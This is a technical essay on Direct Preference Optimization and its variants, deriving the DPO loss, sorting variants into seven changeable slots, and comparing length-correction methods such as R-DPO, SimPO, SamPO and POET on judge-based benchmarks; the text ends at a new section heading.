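# Direct Preference Optimization and its variants: which changes help, and which combine

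## What DPO does and which parts of its loss can be changed

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example consists of a prompt, an answer that a judge preferred and one the judge rejected. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT. RLHF needs a separate model to score answers and a reinforcement learning loop to raise the scores. DPO needs neither, because it has a single loss function that ordinary gradient descent can minimize on a fixed dataset.

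Researchers have since published dozens of variants, and claim that nearly all of them outperform the original. Most variants keep DPO's loss and change one or two of its terms, often the same terms under different names. To judge which changes help, we first need to know where the original loss comes from, what each term does, and which terms can be changed without altering the others.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the training that follows pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer. DPO is a method for preference fine-tuning, which Lambert says mostly shapes the style of answers and adds a smaller gain in capability.

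### Preference pairs and the reward behind them

Preference training usually starts from a model that has learned to imitate given answers token by token, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DPO uses a frozen copy of this SFT model as the reference model and measures how far the trained model has moved from it.

Each preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In the summarization data that Rafailov and colleagues used, the prompt is a Reddit post, the answers are two summaries of it, and a human labeler picked the better one. Models can also write the answers and judge them. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the UltraFeedback dataset for training that has 63,000 pairs, with answers from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

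To learn from such choices one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The model is a simplification because no assignment of rewards can reproduce cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people can have such preferences when different qualities decide different comparisons.

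RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of the log-ratio $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers that the trained model generates, so it grows as the model drifts from the reference. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift. Without the penalty, the model could move toward answers that the reward model scores incorrectly, or collapse onto one high-scoring answer per prompt. Practitioners can't differentiate this objective directly because the answers are discrete samples, so they usually use the reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimization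 (PPO).

### Deriving the loss

DPO reaches the same optimum by algebra. Take a single prompt and write the objective as one average over the model's answers, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y) - \beta \log (\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))]$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

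The denominator is positive for every answer that the reference can produce, but over all answers it does not add up to one. Call its sum $Z(x)$, the partition function. Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy (in reinforcement learning, the model that writes the answers is called the policy). $\pi^*$ shifts the reference model's probabilities towards high-reward answers, and shifts them more when $\beta$ is small.

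This formula had been known for years and was of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both answers of a pair share the prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of the rewards, and the partition function cancels. What remains is a preference probability in terms of two language models. Put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, ask for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most likely, and the DPO loss follows:

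$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred answers, and the average is over all pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Each log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$ acts as a reward and is called an implicit reward. Dropping $Z(x)$ loses no generality, because adding any function of the prompt alone to a reward changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of rewards that differ only by such a function contains a member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

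The proof that DPO is equivalent to RLHF applies only at the optimum, though, and a model trained on a finite dataset may not get near it. DPO training doesn't sample from the model or measure its divergence from the reference. Raheja and Pochhi say that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, and they attribute its tendency to overfit to this.

Even so, DPO worked well enough in the first tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's Reddit summaries beat the human-written references about 61 percent of the time, compared with about 57 percent for PPO's, even though the DPO runs had almost no tuning.

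### The gradient, and one pair worked through

The gradient shows what a training step does to a pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The bracket with the two gradients raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other answer. The factor in front of it, $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, weights each pair by the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong ordering. Pairs the model ranks wrongly get a large weight, and pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide gap get almost none. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight and found that the language model could degenerate.

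Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that, for one pair, training has brought the log-ratio of the preferred answer to +2 and that of the dispreferred answer to −3. The trained model then gives the preferred answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the dispreferred answer about a twentieth. The gap between the log-ratios is 5, and the scaled gap is 0.5. The modelled probability of the recorded preference is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$ and the gradient weight is $1 - 0.62 = 0.38$. At the start of training, when the two models were identical, the gap was 0, the loss 0.69 and the weight 0.5. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the scaled gap would be −0.5, the loss 0.97 and the weight 0.62.

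$\beta$ determines how large the gap must get before a pair has little further influence. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight drops to 0.12 when the gap reaches 20. With $\beta = 0.01$, a common choice for DPO, the gap has to reach 200. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the trained model closer to the reference. The loss depends only on the gap, so log-ratios of −1 for the preferred answer and −6 for the rejected one would give the same loss of 0.47 as the example's +2 and −3. This means the preferred answer can lose probability while the loss falls.

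### One loss with seven slots

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss functions of more than ten DPO variants and sorts their differences into seven kinds of change. Raheja and Pochhi use a coarser classification with three axes (preference model, regularization and data). Their axes make it hard to separate the length normalization of one method from the missing reference model of another, which is necessary for crediting a gain to a single change.

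The following formula extends the combined loss in *RainbowPO* by an explicit margin, an outer weight and an SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,w\, f\Big(\phi\,\big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l) - \gamma\big]\Big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\Big], \qquad s(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|^{\eta}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

| Symbol | Slot | DPO's setting |
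|---|---|---|
| $\eta$ | length normalization | 0 (off) |
| $f$ | link function | $-\log\sigma$ |
| $\gamma$ | margin | 0 |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | reference | frozen SFT model |
| $\phi$, $w$ | scaling of the gap; weight on the whole pair | 1, 1 |
| $\mathcal{D}$ | data source | the pairs as supplied |
| $\lambda$ | SFT term | 0 |

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers tend to have log-ratios that are larger in absolute value. Length normalization ($\eta = 1$) divides the sum by the number of tokens $|y|$ to give an average, so values of $\beta$ with and without it are not directly comparable. *SimPO* (2024) reports that $\beta = 10$ works better in some settings. For a 500-token answer, that is equivalent to multiplying the sum by 10/500 = 0.02, which is in the same range as DPO's 0.01.

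The link function $f$ converts the score gap into a loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) allows $f to be any convex function and obtains several known methods by changing only $f$. The margin $\gamma$, which Zhao and colleagues call home advantage, is the amount by which the preferred answer's score must exceed the other score for the pair to count as a tie. It can be constant or vary from pair to pair.

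There are roughly three options for the reference. The first is to keep the SFT model. The second is to drop the reference, which amounts to setting $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to a constant, so the score becomes a plain log-probability. The third, reference mixing, lies between these two and blends the SFT model with a hypothetical model that has the same per-token gap on every pair.

Scaling needs two symbols because published methods put the scaling factor in two places. A factor $\phi$ inside the link function works like a separate $\beta$ for each pair, so it also changes how soon the gradient weight fades. A weight $w$ outside the link function multiplies the pair's whole gradient without changing how soon that fading happens.

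The data slot covers where the pairs come from, including which model wrote the answers, who judged them, and which pairs were kept after filtering. The SFT term adds a reward for raising the log-probability of the preferred answer, regardless of how the rejected answer's log-probability changes.

The derivation above supports only the original settings. A loss with length normalization or without a reference model no longer follows from reward maximization under a KL penalty, so it needs a separate justification. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the usual argument for SimPO's score, which is that it ranks answers in the same order as the average token likelihood of the model that generates them, while DPO's score often does not. This is a reason to try the change, but experiments are needed to show whether it helps.

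### How seven methods fill the slots

Besides DPO, six methods recur in the comparisons. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic link with a squared one. Sequence likelihood calibration uses a hinge. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to human feedback in the same month DPO appeared. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) drop the reference model and add an SFT term. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) also drops the reference model, and adds length normalization and a margin. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) gives more weight to pairs whose answers the current model is likely to generate. The table follows the one in *RainbowPO*, with some entries made more exact using the formulas.

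| Method | Length normalization | Link | Margin | Reference | Scaling | Data | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | logistic | none | SFT model | none | as supplied | no |
| IPO | no | squared | inside the link (1/2) | SFT model | none | as supplied | no |
| SLiC-HF | no | hinge | inside the link (δ) | only through the SFT term | none | as supplied | yes |
| CPO | no | logistic | none | none | none | as supplied | yes |
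| ORPO | yes | logistic | none | none | implicit | as supplied | yes |
| SimPO | yes | logistic | constant γ | none | none | as supplied | no |
| WPO | no | logistic | none | SFT model | weight $w$ | as supplied | no |

The original table lists no margin for IPO or SLiC-HF, although Zhao and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that both contain a term of that kind. Both descriptions are possible because the margin can be counted as part of the link. For a score gap $z$, SLiC-HF's hinge loss $\max(0, \delta - z)$ can be read as a hinge with threshold $\delta$ or as a hinge at zero with a margin of $\delta$. IPO's $(z - \tfrac12)^2$ can be read in the same two ways. The link and margin are therefore separate components only when the link is logistic, and an experiment that replaces the logistic link with IPO's also introduces a target gap.

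SLiC-HF also differs from DPO more than the unified formulas show. Tang and colleagues present SLiC as DPO with a hinge, as do Raheja and Pochhi. But in the loss Zhao and colleagues give in the appendix of *RainbowPO*, the ranking term compares the policy's log-probabilities without subtracting the reference model's, and the reference model is used only to generate the answer that the SFT term imitates. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the hinge's margin δ may be constant or depend on the prompt.

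ORPO does not fit the general formula because it compares odds, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for pairs the model already ranks correctly, the preference part of ORPO's loss never exceeds a length-normalized logistic loss that has no reference model and multiplies the gap by $1/(1-p(y_l))$. This factor is 2 when the dispreferred answer $y_l$ has a mean token probability of 0.5, and 5 when the mean is 0.8. This is why the table uses the word "implicit". The proof does not cover wrongly ranked pairs, which have the largest gradient weight, so the entry is an approximation.

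WPO's weight is the product of two numbers, one for each answer. Zhou and colleagues compute each number from the current model's token probabilities, averaged over the length of the answer. They treat it as a constant when computing the gradient, so that the model cannot lower its loss by shrinking the weights. WPO normalizes for length only in this weight, and its score is still a plain sum. The original table lists the weight under contextual scaling, together with MallowsPO, whose factor is inside the link function.

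Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO) changes the training data, which none of the seven methods does. It keeps DPO's loss but picks answers that resemble samples from the optimal policy. Other proposals don't fit the formula. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) scores answers one at a time and needs no pairs, and some methods update the reference model during training.

Papers write IPO's loss differently, so settings copied from one may not carry over to another. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) and *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) set a target of $1/(2\beta)$ for the unscaled gap, *RainbowPO* sets a target of 1/2 for the scaled gap, and Raheja and Pochhi set a target of 1 for the scaled gap. The $1/(2\beta)$ and 1/2 targets are equivalent, and the losses that use them differ only by a factor of $\beta^2$, which matters for the learning rate. Raheja and Pochhi's version needs double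 the $\beta$ to give the same target.

Zhao and colleagues call the seven changes mathematically orthogonal, meaning that one can set each without altering the rest. This independence in the formula does not imply that the gains add up, and the gains did not add up in their experiments.

### How researchers measure a gain

Most of the evidence on these variants comes from benchmarks judged by another language model. The most common is AlpacaEval 2, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). The tested model answers a fixed set of 805 instructions, which resemble what users typed into a public demo. GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the same instructions serve as the baseline. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and for each instruction it gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's. The average of these probabilities is the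 raw win rate, so a model that matched the baseline would score 50 percent.

Judges of this kind strongly favor long answers. Dubois and colleagues found that the baseline model's raw win rate rose from 22.9 percent when it was asked for concise answers to 64.3 percent when it was asked for detailed ones. DPO tends to lengthen answers, so a variant could rank higher only because its answers are longer.

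The length-controlled (LC) win rate corrects for this with a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's verdict from three terms: one for the model, one for the difficulty of the instruction, and one for the difference in length,

$$c \cdot \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{length of model's answer} - \text{length of baseline's answer}}{\text{standard deviation of that difference}}\right)$$

Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of what the judge would have decided if both answers were the same length. The baseline model's corrected score ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where human users vote on anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Claude 2.1's corrected score still rose by 5 points when the prompt asked for detail. The regression also doesn't correct for other surface features that sway such judges, such as lists.

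Arena-Hard similarly compares a model's answers to 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena with those of a fixed baseline. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and a judge grades the answers from 1 to 10. It separates preference-trained models poorly. In Zhou and colleagues' runs on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, WPO beat DPO by 24.4 to 20.6 on LC win rate but only by 7.37 to 7.36 on MT-Bench. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems with numerical answers that a program can check, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. It can reveal a loss of reasoning ability that a chat benchmark would miss.

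Zhou and colleagues trained every configuration five times, and the standard deviation of the LC win rate between runs was between 0.5 and 1.7 points, so a gain of one point from a single run is weak evidence. The wording of the judge's prompt also affects the result. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, GPT-4 preferred DPO's 47 percent of the time under a simple prompt and 54 percent under a prompt that also asked about conciseness. Human raters preferred DPO's 58 percent of the time. The raters agreed with one another in only 65 percent of cases, which limits how closely any automatic judge can match them.

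### Names that collide

The abbreviations in this literature are not unique, and a reader who searches for one can easily land on another method.

RPO has at least three meanings. Regularized preference optimization is DPO with an SFT term. Reward-aware preference optimization trains the gap between two answers' implicit rewards to match the gap between their scores from a reward model. *Relative Preference Optimization* contrasts answers to different prompts as well as answers to the same one. R-DPO is DPO with an explicit length penalty, while RDPO or rDPO can also stand for robust DPO, which is designed for data with wrong labels.

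ODPO usually means DPO with an offset, a margin that grows with the difference in quality between the two answers, but it sometimes means online DPO, which samples new answers during training. IPO can mean either the squared loss or the method in *IPO* (2025), which gets preference labels from a language model's own likelihoods and then trains with ordinary DPO.

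## Correcting for response length

DPO's score is a sum over tokens, so it depends partly on an answer's length. Models trained with DPO also tend to write longer answers, as *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) found for the Tülu 2 family. Two likely causes are that the preference labels, whether from people or models, are biased toward long answers, and that the loss amplifies differences in length. Some corrections target the bias in the labels and others target the loss, which helps explain why their results differ so much between tests.

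### Why a sum over tokens depends on length

Suppose two answers have 400 and 200 tokens, and training has given every token a log-ratio of +0.02. The answers' total log-ratios are then 8 and 4, although the model has changed equally per token. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled gap is 0.4, so DPO gives a probability of 0.60 that the longer answer is better. Dividing each total by the answer's length gives 0.02 for both, so they tie.

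If the log-ratio were −0.02 per token, a 400-token answer would score −8 and a 200-token answer −4. Summing over tokens therefore favors longer answers only when the average log-ratio per token is positive. It is positive on answers that the trained model writes itself, because the expected log-ratio over a model's own samples is a KL divergence, which can't be negative.

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, which may explain part of a puzzling result in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024). They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences in which the preferred answers were only slightly longer (79.6 against 75.7 tokens on average in the dialogue data), yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length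 on the training answers, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of its variance on the models' own answers. Park and colleagues attribute this to the model exploiting its implicit reward outside the training distribution, though summing over tokens would produce some correlation by itself.

Length also affects the DPO update, because the longer answer contributes more token gradients. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, tested this by splitting UltraFeedback into two subsets of 27,000 pairs. The preferred answer was always the longer one in the first subset and the shorter one in the second. A 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks after training on the first subset and 40.6 after training on the second. Its accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether answers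 follow explicit instructions, fell from 37 percent before preference training to 6 percent after training on the second subset.

The two subsets differ in content as well as length, so this drop alone doesn't show that the DPO loss is at fault. But Lu and colleagues' corrected loss, SamPO, scored 49.7 on the same short-preferred pairs, so most of the drop came from how DPO handled them.

### A penalty on length

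Park and colleagues' correction, R-DPO, subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward before deriving the loss. The derivation then goes through as it does for DPO, and the penalty appears as one extra term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l) + \alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_l-\rho_w) - \alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

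R-DPO changes only the weight of each pair. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, because the extra length already accounts for part of the preference. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. In the general formula, R-DPO sets the margin separately for each pair, $\gamma = \alpha(|y_l| - |y_w|)$, and leaves the sum over tokens unchanged.

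In Park and colleagues' tests, the penalty brought answer lengths close to those of the SFT model. At a fixed $\beta$ it made no statistically significant difference to the win rate, but it allowed a smaller $\beta$ without the usual growth in length. Penalized models with a small $\beta$ wrote answers as long as those of unpenalized models with $\beta = 0.5$, and had win rates almost 20 percent higher on dialogue and 15 percent higher on summarization.

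Later comparisons found smaller gains. *SimPO*, which tuned each method separately, found that R-DPO's LC win rate ranged from 0.6 points below DPO's to 2.3 points above it across four setups. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) added R-DPO to several rounds of DPO on newly generated answers and found only a limited reduction in length.

### Averages in place of sums

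Length-normalized DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\rho_w - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\rho_l\right)\right]$$

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\rho_l - \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\rho_w\right)\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

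Each answer now contributes the average of its token gradients. If one answer in a pair has 400 tokens and the other has 200, each token in the longer answer has half the influence of a token in the shorter one.

SimPO divides the plain log-probability instead, since it has no reference model:

$$s_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

SimPO's gradient has the same two averaged terms, weighted by $\sigma\big(s_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - s_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_w) + \gamma\big)$, where $\gamma$ is the margin.

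Without a reference model, a reward that sums token log-probabilities would penalize long answers, because log-probabilities are negative. At −1 per token, a 400-token answer scores −400 and a 200-token answer scores −200. When the preferred answer is longer, training has to inflate its probability to compensate. *SimPO* attributes the long, repetitive text that its models produced without length normalization to this effect. Removing normalization also lowered the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9% on a Mistral base model and from 32.1% to 19.1% on its instruction-tuned counterpart.

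Those drops overstate what normalization could add to DPO, because its log-ratio already removes some of the length effect by subtracting the reference model's log-probability. *SimPO* measured the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability. It was 0.82 for SimPO without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. Even so, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were up to 26 percent longer than DPO's and shorter in only one of the four setups.

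### What normalization does to beta

If both answers in a pair have $n$ tokens, the two losses give the same scaled gap when

$$\beta_{\text{average}} = n\,\beta_{\text{sum}}$$

For 300-token responses, a $\beta$ of 0.1 on summed log-ratios corresponds to 30 on averages, and the range that *SimPO* searched for DPO, 0.01 to 0.1, corresponds to 3 to 30. Leaving $\beta$ at 0.1 after switching to averages would be equivalent to using about 0.0003 on sums. A pair's gradient weight would then fall to 0.12 only when the average log-ratios differed by 20 per token, so in practice no pair would lose its influence. A comparison that holds $\beta$ fixed therefore tests a much weaker constraint along with the normalization. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) notes this effective drop in $\beta$ in a trial where normalization lowered scores.

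No single $\beta$ makes the two losses equivalent on a whole dataset. A $\beta$ of 5 on averages is equivalent to 0.05 on sums for a pair of 100-token answers, and to 0.005 for a pair of 1,000-token answers. Normalization puts the two answers in a pair on the same scale, but it also loosens the constraint on the total log-ratio for pairs with long answers.

Lu and colleagues tried a version without the second effect. They multiplied the averaged gap by the mean length of the two answers:

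$$\beta\,\frac{|y_w|+|y_l|}{2}\left(\frac{\rho_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{\rho_l}{|y_l|}\right)$$

This returns $\beta$ to its original scale, and the answers in the example above still tie. On a 13-billion-parameter model, the within-pair correction shortened answers by about a quarter, from 372 to 283 tokens, but it did not improve the LC win rate, which was 14.5 compared with 15.0 for DPO.

### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

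SamPO avoids the division by scoring the same number of tokens from both answers. Write $\rho^t$ for the log-ratio of token $t$. The scaled gap becomes

$$\beta\Big(\sum_{t\in S_w}\rho_w^t - \sum_{t\in S_l}\rho_l^t\Big), \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = \min(|y_w|,|y_l|)$$

where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are random samples of token positions. For a pair with 400 and 200 tokens, SamPO uses all of the shorter answer and a random half of the longer one. Lu and colleagues prefer this to averaging because it retains the variation between tokens. On the 13-billion-parameter model, SamPO's answers averaged 339 tokens and its LC win rate was 17.6.

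Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, keep the beginning of each answer instead. Their method, POET, cuts the longer answer to the length of the shorter one and trains with an unchanged loss. They argue that early tokens matter most because a model generates from left to right, and a poor start makes the rest of the answer worse. When they completed truncated answers and scored the results with a reward model, the quality gap between preferred and dispreferred answers appeared early and then leveled off.

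On a Mistral base model, POET raised DPO's LC win rate from 12.9 to 24.7 and shortened answers by 11 percent. SamPO reached 22.4 in the same setup. SamPO also equalizes token counts but does not prioritize early tokens, so equal counts probably account for most of POET's gain over DPO. When added to SimPO, which already normalizes for length, SamPO did not improve the win rate (19.6, against 20.0 for SimPO alone), while POET raised it to 24.2 and made answers 9 percent longer. The focus on early tokens may therefore have a separate benefit.

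Truncating an answer can also remove the reason it was preferred. In one of three SimPO setups on Llama 3, POET lowered the LC win rate by 2.8 points. That setup had the smallest quality differences between paired answers, and truncation reversed the ranking most often there. Xiao and colleagues advise against POET for tasks such as mathematics, where the decisive tokens come at the end.

### Tülu 3's choice

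Length-normalized DPO became better known through *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for post-training language models. Its developers compared several algorithms on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT checkpoint, and chose length-normalized DPO because it alone beat the checkpoint's average benchmark score of 55.7. These are all the DPO runs in that comparison:

| Loss | $\beta$ | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
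|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 5e-7 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5e-7 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1e-7 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5e-7 | 1 | 57.3 |

The developers did six tuning runs with the normalized loss and one with plain DPO. The best run used the normalized loss and trained for one epoch, which they didn't try with plain DPO. Among the runs with three epochs and the same learning rate, the normalized loss scored between 8.4 points below DPO and 0.5 points above it, and its score rose with every increase in $\beta$. If answers averaged about 300 tokens, even $\beta = 15$ was half as strong as DPO's $\beta = 0.1$.

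These results show that a tuned normalized loss works well, but we can't tell from them how much of the 2.1-point lead over DPO comes from normalization rather than the shorter training. The comparison also lists no answer lengths, although *Tulu 3* gives length bias as the reason for normalizing. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a small language model, still uses the same loss, with $\beta = 5$, and gives the same reason.

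### When shorter answers are better

Correcting for length can shorten answers without improving them. Lu and colleagues' SimPO model for dialogue averaged under 15 tokens per answer and replied "Sure!" where the preferred answer offered to send links. The judge still favored it over the SFT model 79 percent of the time. On Reddit summaries, the SimPO model averaged about 32 tokens per answer, the fewest of any method tested, and won only 33 percent of the time.

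The same model can also improve on one benchmark and get worse on another. On an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, POET made DPO's answers 19 percent shorter and raised the LC win rate from 65.9 to 70.4. The raw win rate fell from 63.3 to 58.2, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, which has no length correction here, fell from 36.3 to 29.1. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower raw win rates to the judge's bias toward long answers. But Arena-Hard's prompts are technical, so some of the missing text may have been useful.

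Human ratings avoid part of this problem. Lu and colleagues had 30 annotators mark answers from a 72-billion-parameter model as acceptable or incorrect. The annotators accepted 78 percent of the answers when the model was trained with SamPO and 72 percent when it was trained with DPO, with the largest difference in logical reasoning (84 against 73 percent). These ratings are the best evidence that a length correction can improve content, though they come from the method's inventors.

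An outside test was less favorable to SamPO. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) trained models on MultiPref, a dataset with about 31,000 judgments by 227 human annotators. DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 68 on an 8-billion one, and SamPO's answers were 36 and 5 tokens longer than DPO's. The annotators favored the longer answer in about 73 percent of the pairs where one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. SamPO removes the effect of summation but leaves that preference in the labels, so I wouldn't expect it to eliminate the extra length, though it is unclear why it added more. The paper did not test length-normalized DPO.

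R-DPO does act against the labels, and it removed 77 and 89 percent of the added length. It also overcorrected, so the trained models' implicit rewards tended to be higher for the shorter answer when lengths differed. At the published strength of $\alpha = 0.02$, answers shrank to 138 tokens and used more Markdown formatting than DPO's, so the model had apparently replaced length with formatting, another superficial feature.

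Ferrara and colleagues' own method, BA-DPO, resembles R-DPO with a coefficient learned from the data. It adds a bias term $\theta$ to the scaled gap when the preferred answer is much longer and subtracts it when that answer is much shorter. The method removed about half of the added length and brought the implicit reward close to neutral.

Learning the coefficient doesn't determine how much length is worth. Ferrara and colleagues prove that preference labels cannot distinguish a real benefit of length from a bias that all annotators share. Adding any amount to the reward for long answers and subtracting it from every annotator's bias leaves the probability of every judgment unchanged. Finding the correct amount of shortening therefore requires information from outside the preference data.

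One such source is a task with checkable answers. Reward models often label preference pairs, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them using correct and incorrect answers of different lengths.

An unbiased model would pick the correct answer equally often at any length. Every model tested in *One Bias After Another* failed this standard. An older model favored long answers, while several newer ones, trained on data curated against verbosity, sometimes preferred short wrong answers to correct ones. If a model of the newer type labels the preference pairs, a length penalty like R-DPO's would worsen the bias toward short answers.

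Length is a sign of quality when the extra tokens contain something the prompt requires, such as the steps of a proof or details the user asked for. In those cases the preferred answer should often be longer, and a fixed penalty per token reduces the weight of the pairs that train the model to answer completely. Length normalization is safer in this respect because it has no per-token penalty, and a longer answer can still score higher on its average log-ratio.

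## The reference model and the margin

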